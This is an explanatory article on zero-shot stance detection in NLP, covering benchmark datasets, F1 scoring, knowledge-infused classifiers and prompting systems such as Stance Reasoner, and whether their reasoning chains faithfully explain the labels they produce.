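# Reasoning from background knowledge in zero-shot stance detection, and whether the rationales are faithful to the answer

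## What is zero-shot stance detection, and why does it need background knowledge?

Stance detection is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A system receives a text and a target, and labels the author's stance toward the target as favor, against or none (pro, con or neutral in some datasets). The target can be a person, an organization, a policy, a product or a whole claim, such as "climate change is a real concern". Researchers use stance detection to follow public opinion during elections and epidemics, and as one step in checking rumors.

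The label describes the stance in a text, which may differ from the author's own stance. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, liken the stance in a message to a public statement and a user's own stance to a private evaluation. Most research uses single messages.

In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) gave crowd workers separate options for tweets that show the author is neutral and tweets that give no clue to the author's stance. Workers chose the neutral option for fewer than 1% of the tweets, so the researchers merged the two options into "none". In practice, "none" mostly means that the reader cannot tell the author's stance, which depends partly on what the reader already knows.

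Stance also differs from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of the language. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tweet whose author calls it terrible to discharge sewage into the sea and no longer dares to eat seafood. The tweet's tone is negative whichever target is chosen, but its stance is against "sewage discharge" and in favor of "environmental protection".

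Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment alone predicts stance. They had people label the same tweets for sentiment, then scored a hypothetical system that converted those labels into stance using the best possible rule for each target. It reached 53.1 out of 100 on an F1 measure (explained below), while an ordinary classifier that used only short sequences of words and characters reached 58.0. About a third of the tweets expressed an opinion about something other than the target, and these were much harder to classify. With a small added feature for mentions of the target, the classifier scored 62.5 on tweets with an opinion about the target and 37.9 on the others. One of these harder tweets calls Jeb Bush "the only sane candidate" among the Republicans, and the target is Donald Trump. The tweet is labeled as against Trump, but a reader can work that out only by knowing that the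 two men were rivals for the same nomination.

### Targets without training data

The easiest setting is in-target stance detection, where a classifier learns from labelled texts about one target, such as Hillary Clinton, and then labels new texts about the same target. In cross-target stance detection, it learns from texts about one target and labels texts about a related one, such as Donald Trump, but someone has to choose a suitable pair. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, argued that choosing pairs does not scale to the thousands of topics people argue about. They proposed zero-shot stance detection, which tests a classifier on a large number of completely new topics, with no human guidance on how they relate to the training topics.

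In stance detection, "zero-shot" means that the system gets no labelled examples *about the target*. The name causes confusion because elsewhere in machine learning it often means no labelled examples of the task at all. A common test is leave-one-target-out, in which researchers train the classifier on every target in a dataset except one, then test it on that one. In *Stance Reasoner*, Taranukhin, Shwartz and Milios (2024) show their system six labelled examples about other targets and still call the method zero-shot, to stay consistent with earlier work on stance.

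In *OpenStance*, Xu, Vucetic and Yin (2022) object to this use of "zero-shot" because such systems still rely on plentiful annotation from the same kind of text. They cite a classifier trained on one collection of debate comments that scored 49.0 on a second collection, from debating websites, where random guessing scores 49.8. Unseen topics within a familiar dataset are apparently a much easier test than unseen topics in general. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter version of the task that uses no labelled stance data of any kind. A result labelled "zero-shot" may come from either version, so it is worth checking what the system was trained on.

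### What a reader supplies

Taranukhin and colleagues illustrate the need for background knowledge with a tweet about Hillary Clinton: "She can't even manage her husband and she wants to be @POTUS". The tweet is labeled as against Clinton, although it doesn't name her or explicitly oppose her.

To label the stance, a reader first needs to know that @POTUS is the Twitter handle of the president of the United States and that Clinton was the Democratic candidate in 2016. These facts show that "she" is Clinton and that "wants to be @POTUS" is about an election. The reader then has to infer that the author is against Clinton, because the author implies that someone who manages her husband badly would manage a country badly and so is not fit to be president. Taranukhin and colleagues write this out as a premise (Clinton is unqualified because she manages poorly) and a conclusion (the author is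 against Clinton).

They do not list another fact that is arguably relevant, which is that the husband is Bill Clinton, whose affair in office was a national scandal. Many readers would use this fact without noticing. Even a short, sensible explanation of a stance can leave out something that helped a person reach it.

Such tweets are common. In Mohammad and colleagues' data, 28% of the tweets for the target Hillary Clinton contained neither "Hillary" nor "Clinton", and 67% of those for the legalization of abortion contained none of the obvious terms ("abortion", "pro-life", "pro-choice"). One user planned to vote for the wife of Monica Lewinsky's ex-boyfriend. A classifier trained on hundreds of tweets about Clinton can learn the association between Lewinsky and Clinton from those examples. A zero-shot classifier has no such examples, so it has to get the connection from another source.

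### The main datasets

Five datasets account for much of the research. The first came from the competition SemEval-2016 Task 6, which had one part with training data for five targets and a second part, on Donald Trump, with none. According to *Friends and Enemies of Clinton and Trump* (2017), nineteen teams entered the first part and only nine entered the second. Allaway and McKeown built VAST (Varied Stance Topics) for the zero-shot setting. The other three are WT-WT, from *Will-They-Won't-They* (Conforti, Berndt and colleagues, 2020); COVID-19-Stance, from *Stance Detection in COVID-19 Tweets* (Glandt, Khanal and colleagues, 2021); and P-Stance, from *P-Stance* (Li, Sosea and colleagues, 2021).

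| Dataset | Source | Targets | Labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 Task 6 | Tweets | Atheism, climate change, feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, legalization of abortion; Donald Trump for testing only | favor, against, neither | 4,870 |
| VAST | Reader comments from *The New York Times* | 5,634 topics, 600 of them in the zero-shot test set | pro, con, neutral | 23,525 (18,545 in the standard splits) |
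| WT-WT | Tweets | Five company mergers | support, refute, comment, unrelated | 51,284 |
| COVID-19-Stance | Tweets | Anthony Fauci, school closures, stay-at-home orders, face masks | in favor, against, neither | 6,133 |
| P-Stance | Tweets | Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders | favor, against | 21,574 |

Stance labels mean different things in different datasets. In WT-WT, "support" means that the author expects the merger to happen, not that the author likes it. An angry tweet warning that cancer patients will suffer if one company buys another is therefore labeled "comment". A tweet reporting that hopes remain for one merger but not for another is labeled "support" for the first and "refute" for the second.

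The third label, "none" or "neutral", also depends on how the dataset was built. Li and colleagues dropped "none" from P-Stance because their annotators could not agree on it. Without it, agreement rose from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. For VAST, Allaway and McKeown's annotators produced only 350 neutral examples, so they made more by pairing comments with randomly chosen topics. A comment about tipping in restaurants paired with an unrelated topic is easy to label neutral, which affects how to interpret VAST scores, as the next part shows.

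### How researchers score a system

The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines two quantities for each label. Precision, *P*, is the share of the system's "favor" outputs that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of the truly favorable texts that the system labelled "favor". F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_{favor} = \frac{2\,P_{favor}\,R_{favor}}{P_{favor} + R_{favor}}$$

The same formula gives a score for "against", and the macro average of the two is

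$$F_{avg} = \frac{F_{favor} + F_{against}}{2}$$

Suppose a test set has 20 tweets, with 8 labelled "favor", 8 "against" and 4 "none". The system outputs "favor" 10 times and is right 6 times, so precision is 6/10 = 0.60, recall is 6/8 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. It outputs "against" 5 times and is right 4 times, so precision is 0.80, recall is 0.50, and F1 is 0.62. The macro average of the two F1 scores is 0.64, which papers often report as 64. A correct "none" doesn't directly raise the score, but labelling a "none" tweet as "favor" or "against" lowers the precision of that label.

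Other papers average F1 over all three labels. If the system in the example outputs "none" for the remaining 5 tweets and is right twice, F1 for "none" is 0.44 and the three-label average is 0.58. The third label lowers the average here but raises it on VAST. In *Enhancing Zero-shot and Few-shot Stance Detection with Commonsense Knowledge Graph* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a standard classifier scored 0.58 on pro, 0.60 on con and 0.88 on neutral for unseen topics. Those random pairings considerably raise the three-label average, which is 0.69.

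The method of averaging across targets also affects the score. On the SemEval data, a system that always outputs the most common label for each target scores 40.1 when the score is computed per target and then averaged, and 65.2 when all the tweets are pooled first. F1 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same labels, averaging method and test set, and often they do not.

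### Adding knowledge before there were chains

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words from very large amounts of text, and it picks up grammar and many facts as it does so. BERT, the model behind most stance systems around 2020, learned by filling in hidden words. Researchers turn it into a stance classifier by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples until it outputs labels. Several groups tried to give BERT the facts it lacked.

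Liu and colleagues took their background knowledge from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts with links such as "is a", "part of" and "antonym". Their program, CKE-Net, finds concepts in the text and in the target and collects the two-step paths that connect them. A second network turns the resulting small graph into vectors, and a classifier combines these with BERT's vectors to choose a label. In their example, the target is "stability" and the text defends job protection for teachers without using the word. ConceptNet links "stability" to its antonym "perturbation", and "perturbation" to "change", which occurs in the text. The score on the unseen topics of VAST rose only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.702. Even on examples where the topic is absent from the text, where such links should help most, accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 62.5%.

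He, Mokhberian and Lerman (2022), in *Infusing Knowledge from Wikipedia to Enhance Stance Detection*, then found that a carefully fine-tuned BERT with no added knowledge scored 70.1, about the same as the graph system. Adding the summary of the target's Wikipedia page to BERT's input, alongside the text and the target, raised the score to 75.3. The summaries help with targets such as "b-12" (a vitamin), which a model can't interpret well if it hasn't encountered them before.

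Their other results fit the idea that knowledge matters most when the target is new. On P-Stance, adding the Wikipedia text improved the score by 0.7 points when the classifier had trained on the same politician and by 5.8 points when it had trained on a different one. The comparison is fairly direct because the baseline was their own version of the same model without the added text.

All these systems take in background knowledge as vectors or extra text, but they output only a label. They don't explain why they classified the tweet as "against".

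### Prompts and reasoning chains

Larger language models made it possible to detect stance without fine-tuning on stance data. A model such as GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, called the prompt, one word or piece of a word at a time. The prompt might contain an instruction, the target and the tweet, and the model's continuation is the label. The prompt can also include a few solved cases, called in-context examples, which affect the output without changing the model itself. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that small changes in a prompt's phrasing or format can considerably change the quality of the output.

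Asking a model directly for a stance label worked poorly at first. When Xu and colleagues tried it with GPT-3 in 2022, the mean score over three datasets was 34.9, below the 38.3 of random guessing.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The prompt can include examples with reasoning for the model to follow, or a phrase like "Let's think step by step". Before giving the label for the tweet about Clinton, the model might write that @POTUS is the president, that the author doubts Clinton's ability to manage, and that the author is therefore against Clinton. Stance Reasoner, the system of Taranukhin and colleagues, uses chain-of-thought prompting. The background knowledge now comes from the model itself and appears in readable sentences.

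The model generates the label after the chain, so the chain is part of the input for the label and can affect it. But that input also includes the tweet and the target. The model could arrive at "against" from the tone of the tweet, or from an association between Clinton and hostile tweets in its training data, and the sentences about @POTUS would be the same. The facts in a chain may also be false. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that a model may invent facts to justify an inference about emotion, and nothing obvious prevents it from doing the same with stance.

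A chain of reasoning can be readable, accurate and convincing without causing the label that follows it. The question is whether the chains in zero-shot stance detection reflect how the model produced the label or justify a label it reached in some other way.

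## How does Stance Reasoner get from a tweet to a label?

Taranukhin and colleagues built Stance Reasoner by prompting a language model, without training one. Their prompt contains six solved examples, followed by the new tweet and its target. The model completes the prompt five times, each time writing a short reasoning chain and then a label, and the system outputs the most common label.

Stance Reasoner was tested with two models that researchers could download and run. LLaMA 65B, which has 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), continues whatever text it receives. Vicuna 13B is a smaller version of LLaMA that its developers trained further to follow instructions.

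### Choosing the task description

The prompt opens with a question that describes the task. Because a model's answers can change with the wording, Taranukhin and colleagues chose the wording by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

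Earlier research found that prompts tend to work better when their language is familiar to the model, meaning that they have low perplexity. For example, if the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1/4, the prompt's perplexity is 4.

The researchers wrote two descriptions by hand and had LLaMA 65B produce 50 paraphrases of each. They combined each candidate with 100 random tweets from the SemEval training data and kept the candidate with the lowest average perplexity. The selected question is what the tweet's "point of view" towards the target could be, followed in the prompt by the options against, favor and none.

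This step uses no labels, but it does use tweets from the same collection as the test tweets, which someone studying a completely new topic might not have.

### The six examples

Each of the six examples in the prompt contains a tweet, a target, reasoning and a label. The reasoning is a premise that interprets the tweet, then an arrow, then a conclusion that gives the author's stance. The table paraphrases all six.

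| Target | Tweet | Premise | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal values | The author is sick of actors who think fame makes them an authority (with a hashtag for Robert Redford) | Celebrities are not political authorities; liberal values are associated with people like Redford, a climate activist | against |
| Immigration | People should be free to choose where they live | The author wants more freedom of movement | favor |
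| Taxes | The author loves sunsets | The author is in favor of nature and beauty | none |
| Conservative Party | Is a woman with a career any less of a mother? | The author questions traditional gender roles, which the party often supports | against |
| Gun control | Mentally unstable people must not become killers | The author wants to keep guns away from them | favor |
| Open borders | Success takes hard work | The author is in favor of hard work and dedication | none |

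None of these targets appears in the test data. The researchers used only tweets with an implicit stance, because those are harder for models to classify, and included one sarcastic tweet and one rhetorical question. They wanted to give the model several ways of reasoning that it could reuse on new targets.

The two "none" examples are less varied. Both pair a target with a tweet on an unrelated subject, much like the random pairings in VAST. The prompt has no example of a tweet that discusses the target without taking a side.

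### Where the background knowledge appears

Taranukhin and colleagues list the background knowledge separately from the reasoning when they explain the tweet about Hillary Clinton and her husband. But the prompt has no separate field for knowledge, and the system does not look anything up. The model has to recall any facts it needs, and either includes them in the premise or leaves them out.

Two of the six example premises contain an outside fact: that Redford is a climate activist, and that the Conservative Party often supports traditional gender roles. The other four mostly restate or interpret the tweet. A model that imitates these four could easily write that Clinton is unqualified because she manages badly, without mentioning that @POTUS is the president's Twitter handle. A reader then couldn't tell from the chain whether the model had used that fact.

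Relying on recall also limits the method to what the model learned in training, so Taranukhin and colleagues expect it to do worse on brand-new topics.

### Five chains and a vote

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same reasoning chain every time. At higher temperatures, the setting adjusts the probabilities and the program picks a token at random according to them. Stance Reasoner samples five chains at 0.7, which favors likely tokens but still produces different chains.

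The vote over the five labels is an existing technique called self-consistency. Let *x* be the whole input (the prompt, the tweet and the target), *r* a reasoning chain and *y* a label. The probability that the model outputs *y* is a sum over all the chains it could write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

The first factor is the probability of writing the chain, and the second is the probability of giving the label after that chain. A model can write far too many chains to add them all up, so the five samples serve as an estimate:

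$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of samples with label } y}{5}$$

The system outputs the label with the highest estimate. Taranukhin and colleagues call that highest value the model's confidence.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the model could write only three chains about the Clinton tweet:

| Chain | Probability of the chain | Probability of "against" after it | Probability of "none" after it |
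|---|---|---|---|
| The author is joking about a marriage, so the author is neutral | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The author implies that Clinton manages badly, so the author is against Clinton | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The author doubts that Clinton is fit to be president, so the author is against Clinton | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |

The total probability of "against" is 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for "none". The most likely chain usually leads to "none", but "against" is the more likely label overall because two differently worded chains both lead to it.

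A single random sample would give "against" 64% of the time, and a vote over five samples would do so about 75% of the time. The vote would still go the other way about a quarter of the time, so five samples give only a rough estimate.

The confidence score is rough too. With three labels and five valid samples, it can only be 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4. A confidence of 0.4 means that the winning label got two votes. The other three votes must go to the two remaining labels, and neither can have more than two, so the split has to be 2-2-1. In other words, 0.4 is always a tie for first place, and something other than the vote has to decide between the two leading labels. (If one of the five outputs contained no usable label, a 2-1-1 split would also give 0.4.)

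Confidence measures how consistent the model's answers are across the five chains, not whether they are correct. If the model has learned something false about an organization, the same error may appear in all five chains and produce a confidence of 1.0.

The vote also makes it harder to say that a chain explains the label, because up to five chains may support the chosen label for different reasons. A reader shown one chain doesn't see the others, including any that led to a different label.

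### Results from 2024

The table gives the average of the F1 scores for "favor" and "against". The prompts in the first two rows contain no solved examples. Question marks flag scores that are probably copying errors, as explained below.

| Method | SemEval, LLaMA 65B | SemEval, Vicuna 13B | COVID-19-Stance, LLaMA 65B | COVID-19-Stance, Vicuna 13B | WT-WT, LLaMA 65B | WT-WT, Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
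| No examples, label only | 45.8 | 46.4 | 31.8 (?) | 48.5 | 66.3 (?) | 65.7 |
| No examples, with a chain | 53.3 | 52.4 | 55.8 | 53.1 | 41.4 | 35.1 |
| Six examples, label only (few-shot) | 58.3 | 52.5 | 52.9 (?) | 51.1 | 69.4 (?) | 64.7 |
| Six examples, with a chain (few-shot chain of thought) | 68.5 | 64.3 | 75.5 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 69.8 |
| Stance Reasoner | 72.6 | 65.9 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.6 |

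On SemEval, adding reasoning to the six examples raised LLaMA 65B's score from 58.3 to 68.5, and the full method reached 72.6. A higher score doesn't by itself show that the reasoning is faithful to the answer. The best fine-tuned system that Taranukhin and colleagues compared it with scored 50.5 on targets left out of its training data. The fine-tuned systems used much smaller language models, so the gap reflects the choice of model as well as the method.

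The results on the other two datasets suggest that one prompt can work across quite different subjects. None of its six examples is about a pandemic or a company merger, yet reasoning chains raised Vicuna's score by 24 points on COVID-19-Stance and by 5 on WT-WT. On COVID-19-Stance, the rest of the method raised LLaMA's score by only 0.7 points and lowered Vicuna's by 0.3.

Many of the original tweets in these two datasets were no longer available, so the researchers filled gaps in the COVID-19 test set with training tweets that had the same target and label. For WT-WT, they drew 100 tweets for each combination of target and label, then merged "comment" and "unrelated" into "none". Their scores on both datasets are therefore not directly comparable with those in other papers.

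### What the examples and the vote each contribute

Taranukhin and colleagues wrote a second prompt, which they call homogeneous, to test how much the choice of examples matters. Its examples were meant to state the stance openly and use no rhetorical devices. They ran both prompts with LLaMA 65B on SemEval, with and without the vote.

| Prompt | One chain | Vote over five chains |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous examples | 66.9 | 68.4 |
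| Stance Reasoner's examples | 70.6 | 72.6 |

The varied examples did better than the homogeneous ones in both columns, and beat them even when only the homogeneous prompt used the vote. The vote added 1.5 to 2 points, and the score rose with the number of chains sampled.

The 70.6 in the table is probably a mistake, because the five per-target scores behind it average 71.1. If 71.1 is correct, the vote adds about 1.6 points with either prompt, and the varied examples add about 4.2.

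It is less clear that variety caused the improvement. The study compares only one prompt of each kind, and both prompts use the same two "none" examples, so only four of the six changed. One of the supposedly explicit examples isn't very explicit. Its target is a ban on police body cameras, and the writer complains that the public can't be trusted to remember events honestly. With the vote, nearly three quarters of the average gain came from one target, the feminist movement, where the score rose from 64.1 to 79.4. The varied examples did slightly worse on Hillary Clinton. The choice of examples clearly matters, but a few lucky examples could have had the same effect as greater variety.

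### Errors in the tables

The preprint's tables contain several other errors, and some of them affect its claims. The main results table and the table comparing the two prompts both give per-target scores for the full method with LLaMA 65B, and the two sets disagree:

| | Atheism | Climate change | Feminist movement | Hillary Clinton | Legalization of abortion | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
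| Main results table | 75.7 | 68.1 | 76.2 | 73.7 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
| Prompt comparison | 73.7 | 66.2 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 68.1 | 72.6 |

Both tables give an average of 72.6, but only the second set of scores has that average. The main table seems to contain the same five numbers under the wrong headings, with 66.2 mistyped as 76.2. The overall result of 72.6 is therefore reliable, but the main table's per-target scores are not.

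Taranukhin and colleagues report a gain of 32 points on atheism over the six-example prompt without reasoning, and their conference slides repeat the figure. In the main table, however, the 32-point difference is in the column for Hillary Clinton, so the text probably names the wrong target. In the prompt comparison's scores, the gain is 34 points on Clinton and 4.5 on atheism, and on abortion the full method scores about a point worse than the prompt without reasoning.

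The question marks in the results table indicate another apparent mix-up. LLaMA's label-only scores on COVID-19-Stance and WT-WT are identical to its SemEval scores for the feminist movement and abortion, both with examples (52.9 and 69.4) and without them (31.8 and 66.3), which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The Vicuna scores do not have this problem, so they are the better guide to how much reasoning chains help on those two datasets.

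When the prompt had no examples, reasoning chains lowered scores only on WT-WT, where Vicuna's fell from 65.7 to 35.1. The average rose for both models on SemEval, and Vicuna's rose from 48.5 to 53.1 on COVID-19-Stance. The text, however, states that chains made performance worse in this setting. The chains may not be responsible for the whole drop on WT-WT, because the prompts with and without them also differed in format, and only one had numbered options.

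### How newer models score

LLaMA 65B is now old, and newer models of about the same size score higher with less help. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection*, Sabbaghan, Zareian Jahromi and Caragea (2026) prompted three models once per SemEval tweet, with no examples. Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.2, Gemini 3 Flash 80.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, 77.2. Their system, which combines several pieces of reasoning about the same tweet, scored 82.9.

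The improvement isn't uniform. On COVID-19-Stance, the same Llama model scored 69.8, below the 76.2 that Stance Reasoner reported on its own version of the test set, mostly because Llama did badly on school closures. Voting over five outputs added less than a point for each of the three models.

Scores for a single model also vary between papers. *MoPrO-SD* (Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.5 for Llama 3.3 70B on SemEval, using a different prompt and an F1 score averaged over all three labels. In that paper, asking for a reasoning chain raised the SemEval scores of three models and lowered those of two. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 rose from 55.4 to 66.6, while Llama fell from 73.5 to 71.8. Chains appear to help most when a model does poorly without them.

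Some newer models can often find the right label without writing out their reasoning first. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) turned off reasoning in GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 and tested them on VAST. GPT-5.6 scored 78.1 on the three-label average, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.5. These scores can't be compared with 72.6 because VAST is a different test.

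Stance Reasoner scored lower when another group ran it. In *MSME*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained 66.8 on SemEval with the same F1 measure, apparently using GPT-3.5. They set the temperature to 0 in their experiments. If they did so for Stance Reasoner too, its five reasoning chains would have been nearly identical, and voting among them would have had almost no effect.

### The Urgenda tweet

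Taranukhin and colleagues discuss a tweet that reads "It's most exciting to witness a major development! @urgenda". The target is the claim that climate change is a real concern. The dataset's annotators labeled the tweet "none", but Stance Reasoner labeled it "favor" in all five samples, for a confidence of 1.0. The premise was that the tweet's author is excited about a major development at an organization that tackles climate change.

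Taranukhin and colleagues conclude that the model's label was correct and that the annotators mislabeled the tweet, probably because they didn't know Urgenda is an environmental nonprofit. By reading other tweets alongside the model's reasoning, they found 88 suspected annotation errors in total. If all of these are in the test set of 1,249 tweets, they make up 7% of it, which is more than the difference in score between many competing systems.

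The number is uncertain, partly because the researchers saw the model's reasoning as they judged each tweet, so a persuasive chain could have influenced them. A disagreement can also come from a tweet that has more than one sensible reading. Even with the Urgenda tweet, someone could accept that its author supports the organization and still think the tweet is too vague to count as a statement about climate change.

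The premise describes Urgenda correctly, but the model may not have recalled anything about it. The prompt contains the target, so a model that had never encountered Urgenda could guess that an organization in a tweet about climate change works on climate change. Swapping Urgenda for an organization that opposes climate policy would help distinguish recall from guessing.

In another example, the tweet complains that only the privileged can afford the doors to opportunity, and ends with the hashtags #privilege and #truth. Annotators labeled its stance on the feminist movement "against", but Stance Reasoner labeled it "none", on the premise that the author is in favor of truth. Taranukhin and colleagues consider the reasoning logically sound and the tweet ambiguous. But the premise reflects only one hashtag from the tweet, and it closely resembles the premises of the two "none" examples in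 the prompt, where the author is in favor of "nature and beauty" or "hard work and dedication". The model may have copied a pattern that usually comes before "none" without interpreting the tweet.

The confidence for that tweet was 0.4, so only two of the five samples had the winning label. Confidence was also 0.4 for a tweet that asks a supporter of abortion rights whether they would "kill a born baby". Stance Reasoner labelled it "against", which matches the annotators, but another label appeared in just as many samples. Taranukhin and colleagues suggest using low confidence to flag ambiguous tweets and rhetorical questions, which would flag both of these tweets.

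### The authors' own limitation

Taranukhin and colleagues present the chains as explanations of the system's predictions, and they checked a sample by hand to see if the reasoning was correct. They found some cases hard to judge. For example, a tweet claiming that women get "over opinionated" when they spend too long out of the kitchen looks hostile to feminism, but a feminist could have written it as a sarcastic reply, so whether a chain is correct depends on how the tweet is read.

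They also acknowledge that a correct chain may have had no effect on the label, as there is "no guarantee that the prediction causally depends on the reasoning steps". In Stance Reasoner's format, the conclusion already names the stance, so the label will nearly always match it. The link between the premise and the conclusion is weaker, because the model could lean towards "against" as soon as it processes the tweet and then write a premise that fits.

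## How do other systems obtain knowledge and connect the rationale to the label?

In Stance Reasoner, one model recalls the facts, writes the reasoning and gives the label in a single output. Other systems get their facts elsewhere, split the work across several prompts, or train a second model. They also differ in how they connect the rationale to the label. A model may write the rationale and then the label, a separate classifier may use the rationale to choose the label, or researchers may give a model the correct label and ask it to explain why it is correct.

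The order of the rationale and the label matters because the rationale can influence the label only if the model generates it first. A rationale generated afterward may still correctly describe what led to the label.

### Looking up facts before answering

*A Logically Consistent Chain-of-Thought Approach for Stance Detection* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduces LC-CoT, which uses three prompts and no training. In the first prompt, the model judges whether the text contains enough evidence to predict the stance. If it doesn't, the model can respond to the second prompt with "QUERY" followed by the facts it needs, and the program sends that query to a separate language model. The third prompt combines the separate model's answer with the text and the target. The model responds with a rule in the form "IF (reason) then (attitude is [label])", imitating a hand-picked example in the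 prompt, and the program extracts the label from the rule.

In their example, the text is "You know email gate must be going nowhere" and the target is Hillary Clinton. "Email gate" is the controversy over her use of a private email server. The system's rule is that email gate has a negative impact on Clinton, so the attitude is against.

The fact is correct, but the reason is based on only half of the sentence. A scandal that is "going nowhere" could be good news for Clinton, and the rule doesn't cover that reading. The same reason would fit almost any text that mentions the emails. *Towards Transparent Stance Detection*, which introduces a system called IRIS, criticizes existing explanations of stance as too coarse, and this rule is a fair example of that problem.

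The if-then format guarantees that each label comes with a reason. It doesn't guarantee that the reason supports the label or that the model relied on it. The second prompt also offers the model a choice between a query and the three labels, so the model may be leaning towards a label before it has asked for any facts. And because the facts come from another language model, there is no document to check them against. (In MSME, a different group, Zhang and colleagues, retrieve background knowledge and clarify what the labels mean before three "expert" modules reason about the text.)

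LC-CoT outscored an earlier chain-of-thought prompt by 82.9 to 78.9 on Hillary Clinton, 70.4 to 68.7 on the feminist movement, 63.2 to 61.5 on the legalization of abortion, 71.7 to 71.6 on Donald Trump and 72.5 to 68.9 on VAST. The researchers didn't test the three steps separately, so the gains could come from the retrieved facts, the if-then format or the example.

### A fixed sequence of steps

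Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Stance*, prescribe what the model should think about and in what order. The model works through six steps:

1. Describe the context, including the topic, the author's identity, the audience and the social and cultural background.
2. State the main viewpoint and intentions.
3. Describe the author's emotional attitude, based on the wording, tone and rhetorical devices.
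4. Compare the text with each possible stance and give each one a probability.
5. Confirm by logical inference that the stance is consistent and reasonable.
6. Give the final label.

Background knowledge comes in at the first step, from the model's own recall. Ma and colleagues write the last step as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid S, t, i, v, e, a, l)$$

where *S* is the text, *t* is the target, and the other five letters are the outputs of the first five steps. As in Stance Reasoner, the text is still part of the input at the end, so the steps may have no influence on the label. In that case, each label would have the same probability with and without them:

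$$p(y \mid S, t, i, v, e, a, l) = p(y \mid S, t)$$

The order of the steps is another problem. By the fourth step, the model has written down a probability for each stance, and in the fifth it is told to confirm the result. This confirmation comes before the final label but may only justify a choice the model has already made.

Ma and colleagues compared four models with and without the steps on SemEval:

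| Model | Without the steps | With the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70.66 | 76.43 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 63.54 | 71.59 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 58.04 | 73.72 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 69.95 | 76.20 |

All four improved, so the steps must have changed some of the labels. The comparison removes all the steps at once, so it doesn't show which ones helped. How much of the improvement is due to prompting is also unclear. The paper presents Chain of Stance as a prompting method, but it lists settings for fine-tuning the models for up to ten epochs (passes through the training data) and doesn't specify which results involved training.

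### Four paths and a calculation

MPRF (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes four rationales for each text, one each on sentiment, facts, expert opinion and public opinion. Each rationale ends in its own label, and the system uses a formula to choose between the labels.

A language model then scores each path for relevance (*r*), strength of evidence (*e*) and logical consistency (*l*). The best weights in their tests gave the path score

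$$s = 0.4r + 0.3e + 0.3l$$

The program adds up the scores of the paths behind each label, weighting each path in proportion to its score. In effect, it compares sums of squares. If the path for "none" scores 8, two paths for "favor" score 5 each, and the path for "against" scores 4, the totals are in the proportion 64 to 50 to 16. The program therefore chooses "none", although "favor" has more paths.

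The final label follows by arithmetic from the four labels and their scores, and this is the only link between rationale and label that anyone can check exactly. But each path's label and the scores come from a model that has the whole text as input, so checking the arithmetic can't establish whether the sentences in the path on facts led to that path's label.

Two features may make the rationales look better than they are. If a path scores below 5 on any criterion, the model rewrites it to strengthen its evidence or fix its logic. The rewritten path may be more plausible without reflecting any more accurately what produced the original label. The system also outputs only the paths that support the winning label.

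In the paper's worked example, the text says that climate change is real and deserves attention, but that it isn't the end of the world and many people exaggerate its effects. The target is the claim that climate change is a real concern. The sentiment path gave "neutral" and the other three gave "against", so the final label was "against". The output does not show this disagreement. Two of the three "against" paths also rely on the same remark about exaggeration, so the vote partly counts one piece of evidence twice.

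With Mistral 7B, MPRF scored between 82.6 and 87.7 on the six SemEval targets. On the feminist movement target, the score fell from 87.7 to 79.1 without the weighting and to 80.6 without the rewriting. The rewriting evidently helps accuracy, but these scores don't measure its effect on faithfulness.

### Analysts, debaters and a judge

*Stance Detection with Collaborative Role-Infused LLM-Based Agents* (Lan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents COLA, a system that gives GPT-3.5 Turbo seven roles, each with its own prompt.

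Three of the roles are analysts. A linguist comments on grammar, rhetoric and word choice, and a heavy social media user comments on tone and implied meaning. A domain specialist explains the people, parties and events in the text and how they relate to the target, so this role should supply most of the background knowledge. For example, relating a tweet with the hashtag #ByeByeGOP to the target Donald Trump requires the knowledge that the hashtag is aimed at the Republican Party and that Trump is a Republican.

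The next three roles are debaters, one for each label. The prompt tells each debater which stance the tweet expresses and asks for the three best pieces of evidence from the analyses. Finally, a judge receives the tweet, the target and the three arguments, and chooses a label.

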